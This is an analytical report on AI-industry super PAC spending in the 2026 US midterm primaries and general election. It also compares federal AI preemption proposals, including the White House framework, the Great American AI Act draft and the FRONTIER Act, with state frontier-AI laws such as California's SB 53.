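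### The primaries

Leading the Future's three candidates won Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina in early March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, the group had mixed results in Illinois, where its Democratic arm, Think Big, backed two former members of Congress.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Amount | Primary result |
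|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th | Leading the Future | $500,000 | Won |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | Leading the Future | $750,000 | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | About $500,000 | Won |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | Leading the Future | $1.1 million | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | Leading the Future | $1.4 million | Lost |
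| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th | Public First | $1.6 million | Won narrowly |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | Public First | $1.5 million | Won after a runoff |

Foushee's primary is probably the best example of a race that AI money could have decided. She was a sitting member of Congress, yet she led by only just over 1,000 votes when the race went to a recount. A $1.6 million campaign could plausibly have swayed that many people. Public First also backed Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who reached the general election after a runoff, and Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat who went to a runoff against Representative Julie Johnson.

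According to an Associated Press headline carried by Fortune, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries and "mostly lost". Most of the money spent on losing efforts came from crypto groups. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $10.3 million that crypto groups spent against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a House race, both of whom won.

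In April, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million for three more Republicans, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed two of the three. By July, Leading the Future's network had been on the winning side in 25 of 28 primaries, and Public First had been on the winning side in all of its primaries except Bores's, according to a CNBC report reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

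Both networks also spent in Utah, but in separate races. Think Big spent $1.1 million to help Ben McAdams, a Democrat in the 1st District, while Public First's Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent almost $1 million on Celeste Maloy, a Republican in the 3rd, who won her primary. Their combined spending was well above the $1.3 million that KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) had counted ten days before the vote. Doug Fiefia won his state senate primary the same day after campaigning against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money", in the words of Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

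These figures exclude state contests. Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Meta put $45 million into its own group, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $65 million into other new PACs, Particle News reported.

### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was for the Manhattan House seat of Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. Bores, a member of the state assembly and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was one of many Democrats in the race. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. He "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" at that point, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, and the attack helped his campaign.

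By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, then spent its first $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote on 23 June, AI groups had spent far more for Bores than against him.

News reports gave very different totals for the race, mainly because they counted different groups:

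| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $8.1 million to $8.2 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores |
| $13.2 million | Jobs and Democracy's spending for Bores |
| $21.3 million | Those two networks together |
| About $15 million | A press figure for Public First's support |
| Nearly $19 million | Three AI-focused PACs that supported Bores |
| $27 million | The three PACs and Leading the Future together |

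Sledge's total of $21.3 million counts only the two main networks ($13.2 million plus $8.1 million). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) adds two other groups that supported Bores. They were probably You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Gage lists both as allies of Public First. Their money brings the total to $27 million, the figure in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

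White's figures support the larger total. She puts crypto and AI spending on New York's 12th District and the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races at $105.6 million. About $64.2 million of that went to Ohio and about $14.1 million to Nebraska, which leaves about $27.3 million for New York. The figure of about $15 million comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That figure is too high for Jobs and Democracy alone and too low for all three PACs, so it may include some of the allies' spending.

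Most of the money for Bores came from donors the public cannot identify. Between April and June, Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Together, these roughly equal what Jobs and Democracy spent on Bores. The restriction on Anthropic's gift should have kept the company's money out of the nearly $10 million from the nonprofit.

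Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won the primary with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. No AI group had spent heavily on Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him.

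Leading the Future kept the author of a frontier AI law out of Congress, but voters chose someone with similar views. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the network had refrained from "saying a word celebrating Bores's loss", which suggested to him that it knew it was not responsible. The Argument also judged the campaign against Bores a failure. The network's attack was supposed to frighten other politicians, following the Fairshake model, but those who watched this race saw an obscure candidate become famous and attract $19 million of support. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

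Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the network had hoped to say it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". The race also used up most of the network's election money. At the end of June its three super PACs had a combined $2.1 million or so, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million. Public First Action could still have sent them more, but they spent little in the autumn.

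### Why the advertisements left out AI

Most voters who saw these campaigns would not have known they had anything to do with AI. Before the Texas primary, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, ran an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the closest it came to mentioning AI was a reference to technology investment that would help "defeat China". In Illinois, advertisements praised Democrats for things such as voting for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Particle News found that AI groups' advertisements were mostly about immigration, Trump and health care.

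Some of Public First's advertisements had just as little to do with its cause. In New York, Jobs and Democracy defended Bores against attacks over his former job at the software company Palantir.

According to Political Bytes (2026), Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the debate over AI was still in its early stages and would develop over future elections. Brad Carson of Public First argued that concerns about the cost of living cannot be separated from technology policy, because voters want to know whether the economy works for ordinary people or only for "tech billionaires".

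A super PAC that wants influence in Congress needs its candidate to win and to know who helped, so it can advertise on whatever subject wins votes. AI was not such a subject in the first half of the year. When Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue.

Leading the Future also had an unpopular message. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, so an advertisement that praised a candidate for supporting the AI industry might have lost more votes than it won. Public opinion favored Public First's position, but few people were basing their vote on AI.

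As AI became more prominent in the autumn, some groups began to talk about it. Leading the Future set up a super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres. The new PAC started advertising in mid-October. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports the AI industry, ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group supported the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, who lost.

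Even these advertisements contained little about preemption. Voters had heard almost nothing about a national AI standard or about Congress protecting state laws, so a candidate who won with a network's help could not claim that they had endorsed either.

### The Delaware companies

It is also hard to find out who made the advertisements. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. American Mission paid $17.4 million to one called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another called Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The work they paid for included producing advertisements, buying airtime and consulting.

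The FEC filings still show which candidate each expenditure supported or opposed, so the totals for each race are unaffected. But the companies may have passed the money on to other firms that the filings don't name. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, which complained to the FEC about this in May, suggested that the real suppliers might not want to be identified. If one of them also worked for a candidate's campaign, that could point to illegal coordination.

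Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and nobody has established otherwise. The FEC could not rule on them before the election because it had too few commissioners to act on complaints.

### The general election

The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely withdrew. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, although it had recently reported $34 million in the bank. Public First had spent $1.1 million, almost all of it in the preceding few days. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Five percent of the two networks' combined total of about $59 million would be roughly $3 million.

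Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, Public First's spokesperson, said that Leading the Future was "going dark" and losing its biggest backers. Both men oppose the network, which did not give Sledge an explanation. Unpopularity may well have been the main reason Leading the Future spent so little, but it does not explain why Public First, whose position was popular, did the same. Another reason is that most House seats are safe for one party, so a group that wants to influence who fills them has to act in the primary.

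Leading the Future's one large contested race was in South Carolina, where it supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending on the race at $4.8 million. Other counts range from the $3.2 million that Transformer found in FEC filings to Citation Needed's $5.2 million, which includes money from Building the Future. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that no other candidate had received a third as much from pro-AI groups. He attributed this to an industry "desperate to maintain allies" rather than to any outstanding support for AI by Graham.

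According to WIRED's reporting, which Stan summarises, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in the end, mostly in safe seats. The main contested results for both networks were:

| Race | Network's position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $3.2 million to $5.2 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Lost |
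| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Texas 35th | Public First for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | $1.5 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,400 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
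| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

Gage concludes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered. That is a little harsh, because *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the money for Buckhout as primary spending. She won the primary in March, when Axios thought her district was so Republican that her victory in November was all but guaranteed. She then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, after Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, spent $612,000 opposing her.

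The Democrats Public First supported won, including Manny Rutinel, who defeated Evans in Colorado, and Scott Wiener in California. Most of its Republicans lost. The three losing Republicans in the table account for about half of what the network had spent supporting Republicans by October, and Mealer also lost. In Florida's 25th District, Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. The defeats hurt the network's effort to gain Republican allies in Congress, but their common cause had little to do with AI. It was a national swing to Democrats, who gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress.

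### How win rates mislead

A super PAC's candidates can win most of their races even if its spending doesn't affect any of the results. White shows this by sorting races by how competitive they are. In her *Election results* tracker, a general election is competitive if the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections, rates it a toss-up or as only leaning to one party. In other general elections, one candidate is likely or almost certain to win. For primaries, she looks at whether the polls are close.

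Crypto and AI groups together entered 171 contests. The 105 safe bets made up 61% of the contests but received only 18% of the money, and the 44 competitive contests received 72%. One safe bet was Dan Koh, a Massachusetts Democrat who led his primary by 15 to 20 points while Think Big spent more than $700,000 to support him.

Fairshake, the crypto network, is the clearest case. A spokesman claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing campaigns. It lost the Ohio Senate race after crypto groups had put $64 million into it, but in a win rate that loss counts the same as a $150,000 donation in a safe seat.

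Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 25 of 28 primaries, but this is poor evidence that the network could defeat someone who defied it, because it often chose candidates who were already strong, such as Steinmann, whom Trump had endorsed. The wins are still valuable to a group seeking allies in Congress, since many were in districts where the nomination almost guaranteed the seat.

On 4 November, White reported that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million behind the losers. But most of that money was spent by crypto groups in Ohio. She also combines AI groups that disagree with each other, although she notes that the industry's other super PACs would hardly consider Rutinel's win their own.

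Every general-election candidate targeted by groups that opposed the AI industry lost. Guardrails Alliance targeted five, and Tomorrow Together, a group led by a former aide to Kamala Harris, targeted six. Both lists included Jon Husted, the Republican in Ohio. Gage warns readers to treat this record carefully, because most of the targets were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." The defeat in South Carolina supports the statement about the industry better than it supports Carson's, since the candidate Public First spent the most on and most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future did not claim victory. It described its work as "a multi-cycle effort" and said that "2028 will show who actually cares". It still has more than $20 million unspent.

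### Money, results and votes in Congress

Knowing whether AI money changed a result requires knowing how the candidate would have done without it. Comparing winners with losers is not enough, because the networks did not choose candidates at random. Lasher, for example, was expected to beat Bores and did. Leading the Future's $8 million may have caused Bores to lose, or its early attacks may be the only reason he came close. The vote is consistent with both explanations. The networks also spent against each other in that race, so their efforts may have partly cancelled out.

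The effect on legislators is even harder to measure. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". No tally will show when a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of Leading the Future or introduces one in the hope of Public First's support.

Spending can also make a network look more influential than it is. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million in the primary to support Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. In September, Newsweek rated Torres 3.4 on a scale from 1, for an AI sceptic, to 5, for a booster. He may have held those views long before the network supported him, and they may be why it did. The Campaign Legal Center says that election spending often shapes what successful candidates do in office. Researchers could test this for AI by comparing the preemption votes of members backed by AI money with those of similar members who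 were not. They would also need to check what both groups had said about preemption before the spending.

### Public opinion and the data centre votes

Polls suggest that most Americans are worried about AI, but the results depend on how the question is asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a few months earlier AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in another survey. Opinion may have changed, as the campaign had made data centres far more prominent by November. The questions also differed. Voters in the exit poll could call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, health care and immigration, whereas the ranking compared issues with each other. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about electricity bills could have agreed.

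A Data for Progress poll found that about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and few voters know who paid for an advertisement, so the effect in a real election would probably be much smaller. It could also hurt candidates backed by Public First, whose committees are AI super PACs too.

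None of these questions was about preemption. Someone who thinks the risks of AI outweigh its benefits might want Congress to set strict rules for the whole country, or might trust the states more. The same goes for the 69% in Anthropic's February announcement who thought the government was doing too little. Many people would probably say yes if a pollster asked whether the country needs one national standard for AI, and many would probably say no if asked whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own AI safety laws. Both questions could describe the same bill, and neither specifies how strict the federal rules would be. A useful poll would describe the federal rules and the state rules they replace, and ask which people prefer.

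The results on data centres were much clearer. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost half of them in Ohio. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres also helped shape key races for Congress. The measures were not a random sample, because opponents are most likely to get one onto the ballot where a project is already unpopular. Even so, the result is remarkable, and it matches national polling on local data centres.

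These votes were more about land, electricity and water than frontier models, so they are weak evidence of support for laws like SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They do show that voters will use local authority over the AI industry when they have it. Trump's executive order proposed leaving data centres largely to the states, so a federal law that followed it could override every state law on frontier models and still leave these local decisions in place.

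## The federal bills of 2026 and their preemption clauses

Between March and November 2026, the main federal AI proposals shifted toward requiring more of developers and, on the whole, preempting less state law. The White House first urged Congress to end state regulation of AI development without offering a frontier safety law in return. By November, a sponsor of the leading House bill wanted to let stronger state laws stand. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so the state laws remained in force.

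### The White House framework of March

Trump's executive order had called for a recommendation to Congress, and the White House published it on 20 March. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a list of goals in seven parts, with no statutory text. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and says that states should not:

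- regulate AI development, because it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security
- unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it
- penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law

States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep control over where companies put data centres and over their own governments' use of AI.

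Some laws could fall on either side of this line. Colorado's 2026 law, for instance, requires lenders to tell people when software materially influences a decision about their loan. The state would call that consumer protection. A lender could answer that the notice burdens its use of AI for something it may lawfully do without AI. Congress would have to define when a burden is "undue" or leave the question to the courts, and the Cruz-Blackburn compromise had the same problem in 2025.

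The framework would more clearly preempt frontier laws such as California's SB 53, because they regulate AI development, and it has almost nothing to replace them. The White House wanted Congress to require age checks and protections against self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use. For the most capable models, it asked only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand them and plan for the dangers. It also opposed creating any new federal body with the power to write AI rules. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* says frontier risks are "not a major focus of the document".

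Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry praised the framework for seeking to override state laws on developers' liability and for avoiding a new regulator. It also warned that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom the effort. EPIC, the privacy group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported. The plan was close to what Leading the Future had campaigned for in 2025. It had hardly any safeguards for frontier models, so it did not meet Public First Action's condition of stronger safeguards.

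Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had withdrawn from the 2025 compromise, released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House released its framework. According to Alston & Bird, the draft shared most of the framework's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. It would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Her office's text puts preemption in the last title, after rules on subjects such as training data and labels showing where content came from. This order fits her 2025 argument that Congress should regulate before it stops the states from doing so.

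### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a House Democrat who would support a bill to preempt state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to LawAI. On 4 June they and four other members, two from each party, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to get comments before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put it at 269 pages, many of them about jobs, education and cybersecurity.

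The draft's safety rules mostly copied the state frontier laws. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Whistleblowers who faced retaliation could win reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

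The main addition was a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. Illinois requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its own framework. Under the draft, the auditor would also judge whether the framework was good enough to control catastrophic risks. Companies would need these audits every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

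CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, would license the auditors. Its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. The federal and state attorneys general could enforce the rules, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office argued that with several enforcers the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". States could still act if an administration disliked the law and didn't enforce it.

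In return, states could not make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They would keep their laws on the use and deployment of AI, their generally applicable laws, and common-law claims, such as those over defective products. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) separated the state laws that the draft would "federalize", including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from those it would "preempt". Roll Call pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction; states could enforce neither kind.

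The distinction describes a difference in what would replace the state laws. The draft contained close federal counterparts to the frontier laws. But it would also have blocked California's AB 2013, which makes developers of all sizes post summaries of their training data, and the part of the state's SB 942 that requires large AI services to mark generated images, audio and video. In place of AB 2013, Trahan's office offered disclosure by frontier developers, which would have left smaller companies with no duty to describe their data. In place of the SB 942 requirement, it offered voluntary standards.

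The line between developing a model and deploying it would also have caused disputes. For example, a state law forbidding chatbots to give children instructions for self-harm would look like a rule about deployment, because a company could comply by adding a filter to a finished product. If the law also required the company to test the model for this danger before release, a court might call that part a rule about development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such disputes over laws that affect how companies train, test or design their models.

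### Reactions to the June draft

The three co-chairs of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, rejected the draft the day it came out, in unusually harsh language for a bill from a member of their own party. They said in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment", and that many of the groups they had consulted agreed it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

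Public First's network had supported Foushee in her primary and praised Gottheimer in an advertisement. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advertised in Massachusetts against Trahan's plans days before the release. He called preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace a floor of state laws with a federal ceiling. None of this shows that the network's help changed the co-chairs' minds. Lieu signed the same statement, and many groups with no stake in Public First also opposed the draft.

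State lawmakers wrote to Congress on 16 June that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws", and mentioned harm to children, workers, artists and consumers (ARI, 2026). Their claim overstates the draft's effect, because most laws on those subjects regulate how people use AI, which the draft would still let states do. Their stronger point was that three years is a long time to restrict legislators when the technology changes so quickly. Trahan's office defended the time limit as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject. But Congress could extend the ban, and companies used to it would press for that.

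Two days later, more than 130 organisations asked Congress to reject the draft. Their letter, reproduced in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), acknowledged "some worthwhile provisions" on standards, training and transparency, but the groups thought Congress could pass those separately. They did not object to national rules, and urged Congress to "[s]et a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). The letter also called for "far stronger protections than the state laws", which is close to Public First Action's condition.

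J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that "Big Tech is celebrating" the proposal, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). But Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups also opposed the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements on companies.

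OpenAI and Anthropic both set out their terms for preemption within a week of the release. OpenAI, in its agenda of 3 June, accepted preemption in exchange for a comprehensive federal framework on the same risks, which the draft came fairly close to providing. Anthropic demanded much more in its framework of 10 June. The draft would not have met its terms because it gave no official a general power to stop a dangerous model.

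### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It went to two House committees and was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections and the titles on jobs and education, changed the preemption clause, and added a power for the government to halt models.

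The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depend on a developer's size, measured over three years:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Companies that also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government.
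- Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also pay a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum standards for the frameworks and license the verifiers, who would have to prove their independence from the industry. The verifiers would then assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be difficult because there is no agreed method for weighing, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of thousands of deaths. A very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

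The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

The power to halt a model belongs to the secretary of commerce and works in stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and orders the developer to suspend or restrict it. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
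2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that with a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order before the last stage. A company might therefore have to withdraw its main product for more than six weeks because a political appointee ordered it. Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon shows why a developer would worry about that. In return, the bill offers some protection by barring any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bar would not apply to an official who gave a different reason,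 such as a disagreement over a military contract.

| | White House framework, March | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Nobody | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
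| Power to halt a model | None | None, apart from injunctions for breaking the rules | Secretary of commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Main enforcers | Existing agencies | CAISI, federal and state attorneys general | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general |
| State laws displaced | Rules on AI development, undue burdens on use, penalties for others' misuse | Rules specifically on developing any AI model | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
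| Length of preemption | No limit given | Three years | No expiry date |

The bill met only some of Anthropic's June terms. Its deadline for reporting incidents was much shorter than the 15 days in Anthropic's framework, and the secretary could act without going to court first. But Anthropic wanted the rules to start at a tenth of the bill's computing power threshold and the government to be able to act on a significant risk before it became imminent.

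Anthropic's leaked October draft would have displaced state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act. It let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the House bill required licences, and it required the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before stopping any model. Anthropic's lobbyists were showing Congress a proposal that offered weaker federal oversight in return for preemption than a bill a Republican and a Democrat had already introduced.

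Leading the Future had reason to be disappointed with the House bill too. The bill would have created a single standard for catastrophic risk but left most other state AI laws in place, including the hiring and lending rules that affect far more businesses. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA, the technology trade group, was not among the nine organisations Trahan's office quoted praising the bill on 28 July.

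### Section 9(b)

The preemption clause, section 9(b), bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, audits or other checks by outsiders, and reporting safety incidents. Trahan's office described this as matching preemption to the functions the federal law would take over. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause was aimed at.

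Four savings clauses protect other state laws:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for the companies and people who use AI systems, as long as these put no duties on developers about training, testing or releasing models
- laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems
- rules on state governments' own use of AI

The FRONTIER Act would have let Utah pass roughly half of HB 286, a failed bill that the White House had called unfixable. The state could require chatbot companies to publish a child protection plan, because that protects minors, but it could not require the largest developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

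The word "new" is ambiguous, and the sponsors could have avoided the dispute by deleting it. It might mean duties that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, in which case the existing frontier laws would survive. The sponsors clearly did not intend that, since they named those laws as targets. "New" might instead mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, which would let a state copy the federal rules into its own law and enforce them itself.

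The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It bars state rules for anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. If a model trained with half that computing power turned out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer would have no federal duty to disclose this, and no state could impose one.

The July bill probably does not preempt injury lawsuits, but this is less clear than it was under the June draft, which expressly preserved common-law claims. The July bill does not mention them, and Section 9(b) uses the word "requirement", which courts have sometimes applied to injury suits. If a victim's family sued a developer for failing to warn the public about a dangerous capability, the developer could argue that the claim is preempted because such a warning is a disclosure about catastrophic risk.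 The family would reply that negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI developers. The family would probably win on this point, but a sentence preserving such lawsuits would avoid the dispute.

### California's safety framework under each proposal

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The White House plan would eliminate both duties without similar replacements. The June draft would make them unenforceable for three years but would impose almost identical federal duties.

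The FRONTIER Act might treat the duty to publish a safety framework differently from the duty to follow it. Section 9(b) clearly covers publication, because that is disclosure, but following the framework is not disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. California could therefore argue that its attorney general may still sue a company for breaking its own safety promises. The company would answer that the sponsors meant to displace SB 53 and that the two duties belong together. I think California has the better argument on the wording, but a judge who gave weight to the sponsors' summary could decide the other way.

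Whether California's duty survives preemption would matter even though the federal bill lets state attorneys general enforce the federal duties. If the US attorney general sued first over the same violation, California's suit under the federal law would have to wait. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and delay the state's suit for years. If California's duty survived, the state could avoid this delay by suing under state law.

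Company size matters as well. Take an invented developer that has trained one frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years:

| Proposal | California's duty to publish a framework | Federal duty to publish one |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Gone | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Suspended for three years | Yes, because revenue exceeds $500 million |
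| FRONTIER Act, July | Gone | None, because AI spending is below $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor, November | Probably stands | None, if the thresholds stay the same |

This company would have to publish less under the July bill than it does today. The gap affects only a few developers, since most companies that train frontier models spend far more. But Congress could close it easily by preempting state rules only for developers that have the matching federal duty.

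SB 53's whistleblower protections would survive the July bill because they fall outside the three areas it would preempt. The June draft could have replaced them with a federal version that, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, lacked California's requirements that companies tell employees about their rights and give them a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company.

Fines would probably rise under either bill. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the federal bills count each day as a separate violation, so their fines for a single long violation look much larger. A developer that withheld its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the federal bills. The Future of Privacy Forum read the June draft differently, as possibly capping fines at $1 million a day, and thought the state laws might be stricter if a company committed several violations at once.

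### The September bill and the voluntary accord

In September, Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 moratorium effort in the Senate, blocked a bill there that would have required developers to give the federal government access to their models 45 days before release. AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump that month.

The blocked bill was stricter on timing than either of the Obernolte-Trahan texts, which let a developer publish its safety report on the day it releases a model. It would have made developers wait at least 45 days between giving the government access to a model and releasing it. That delay would have put a developer at a disadvantage when competitors release new models every few weeks, but it would have given government experts time to find a dangerous capability before anyone could misuse it.

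The administration had already chosen a voluntary approach. In early June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before release, for national security and cybersecurity. Companies can leave such schemes, so the schemes depend on the companies' goodwill and on pressure from the White House.

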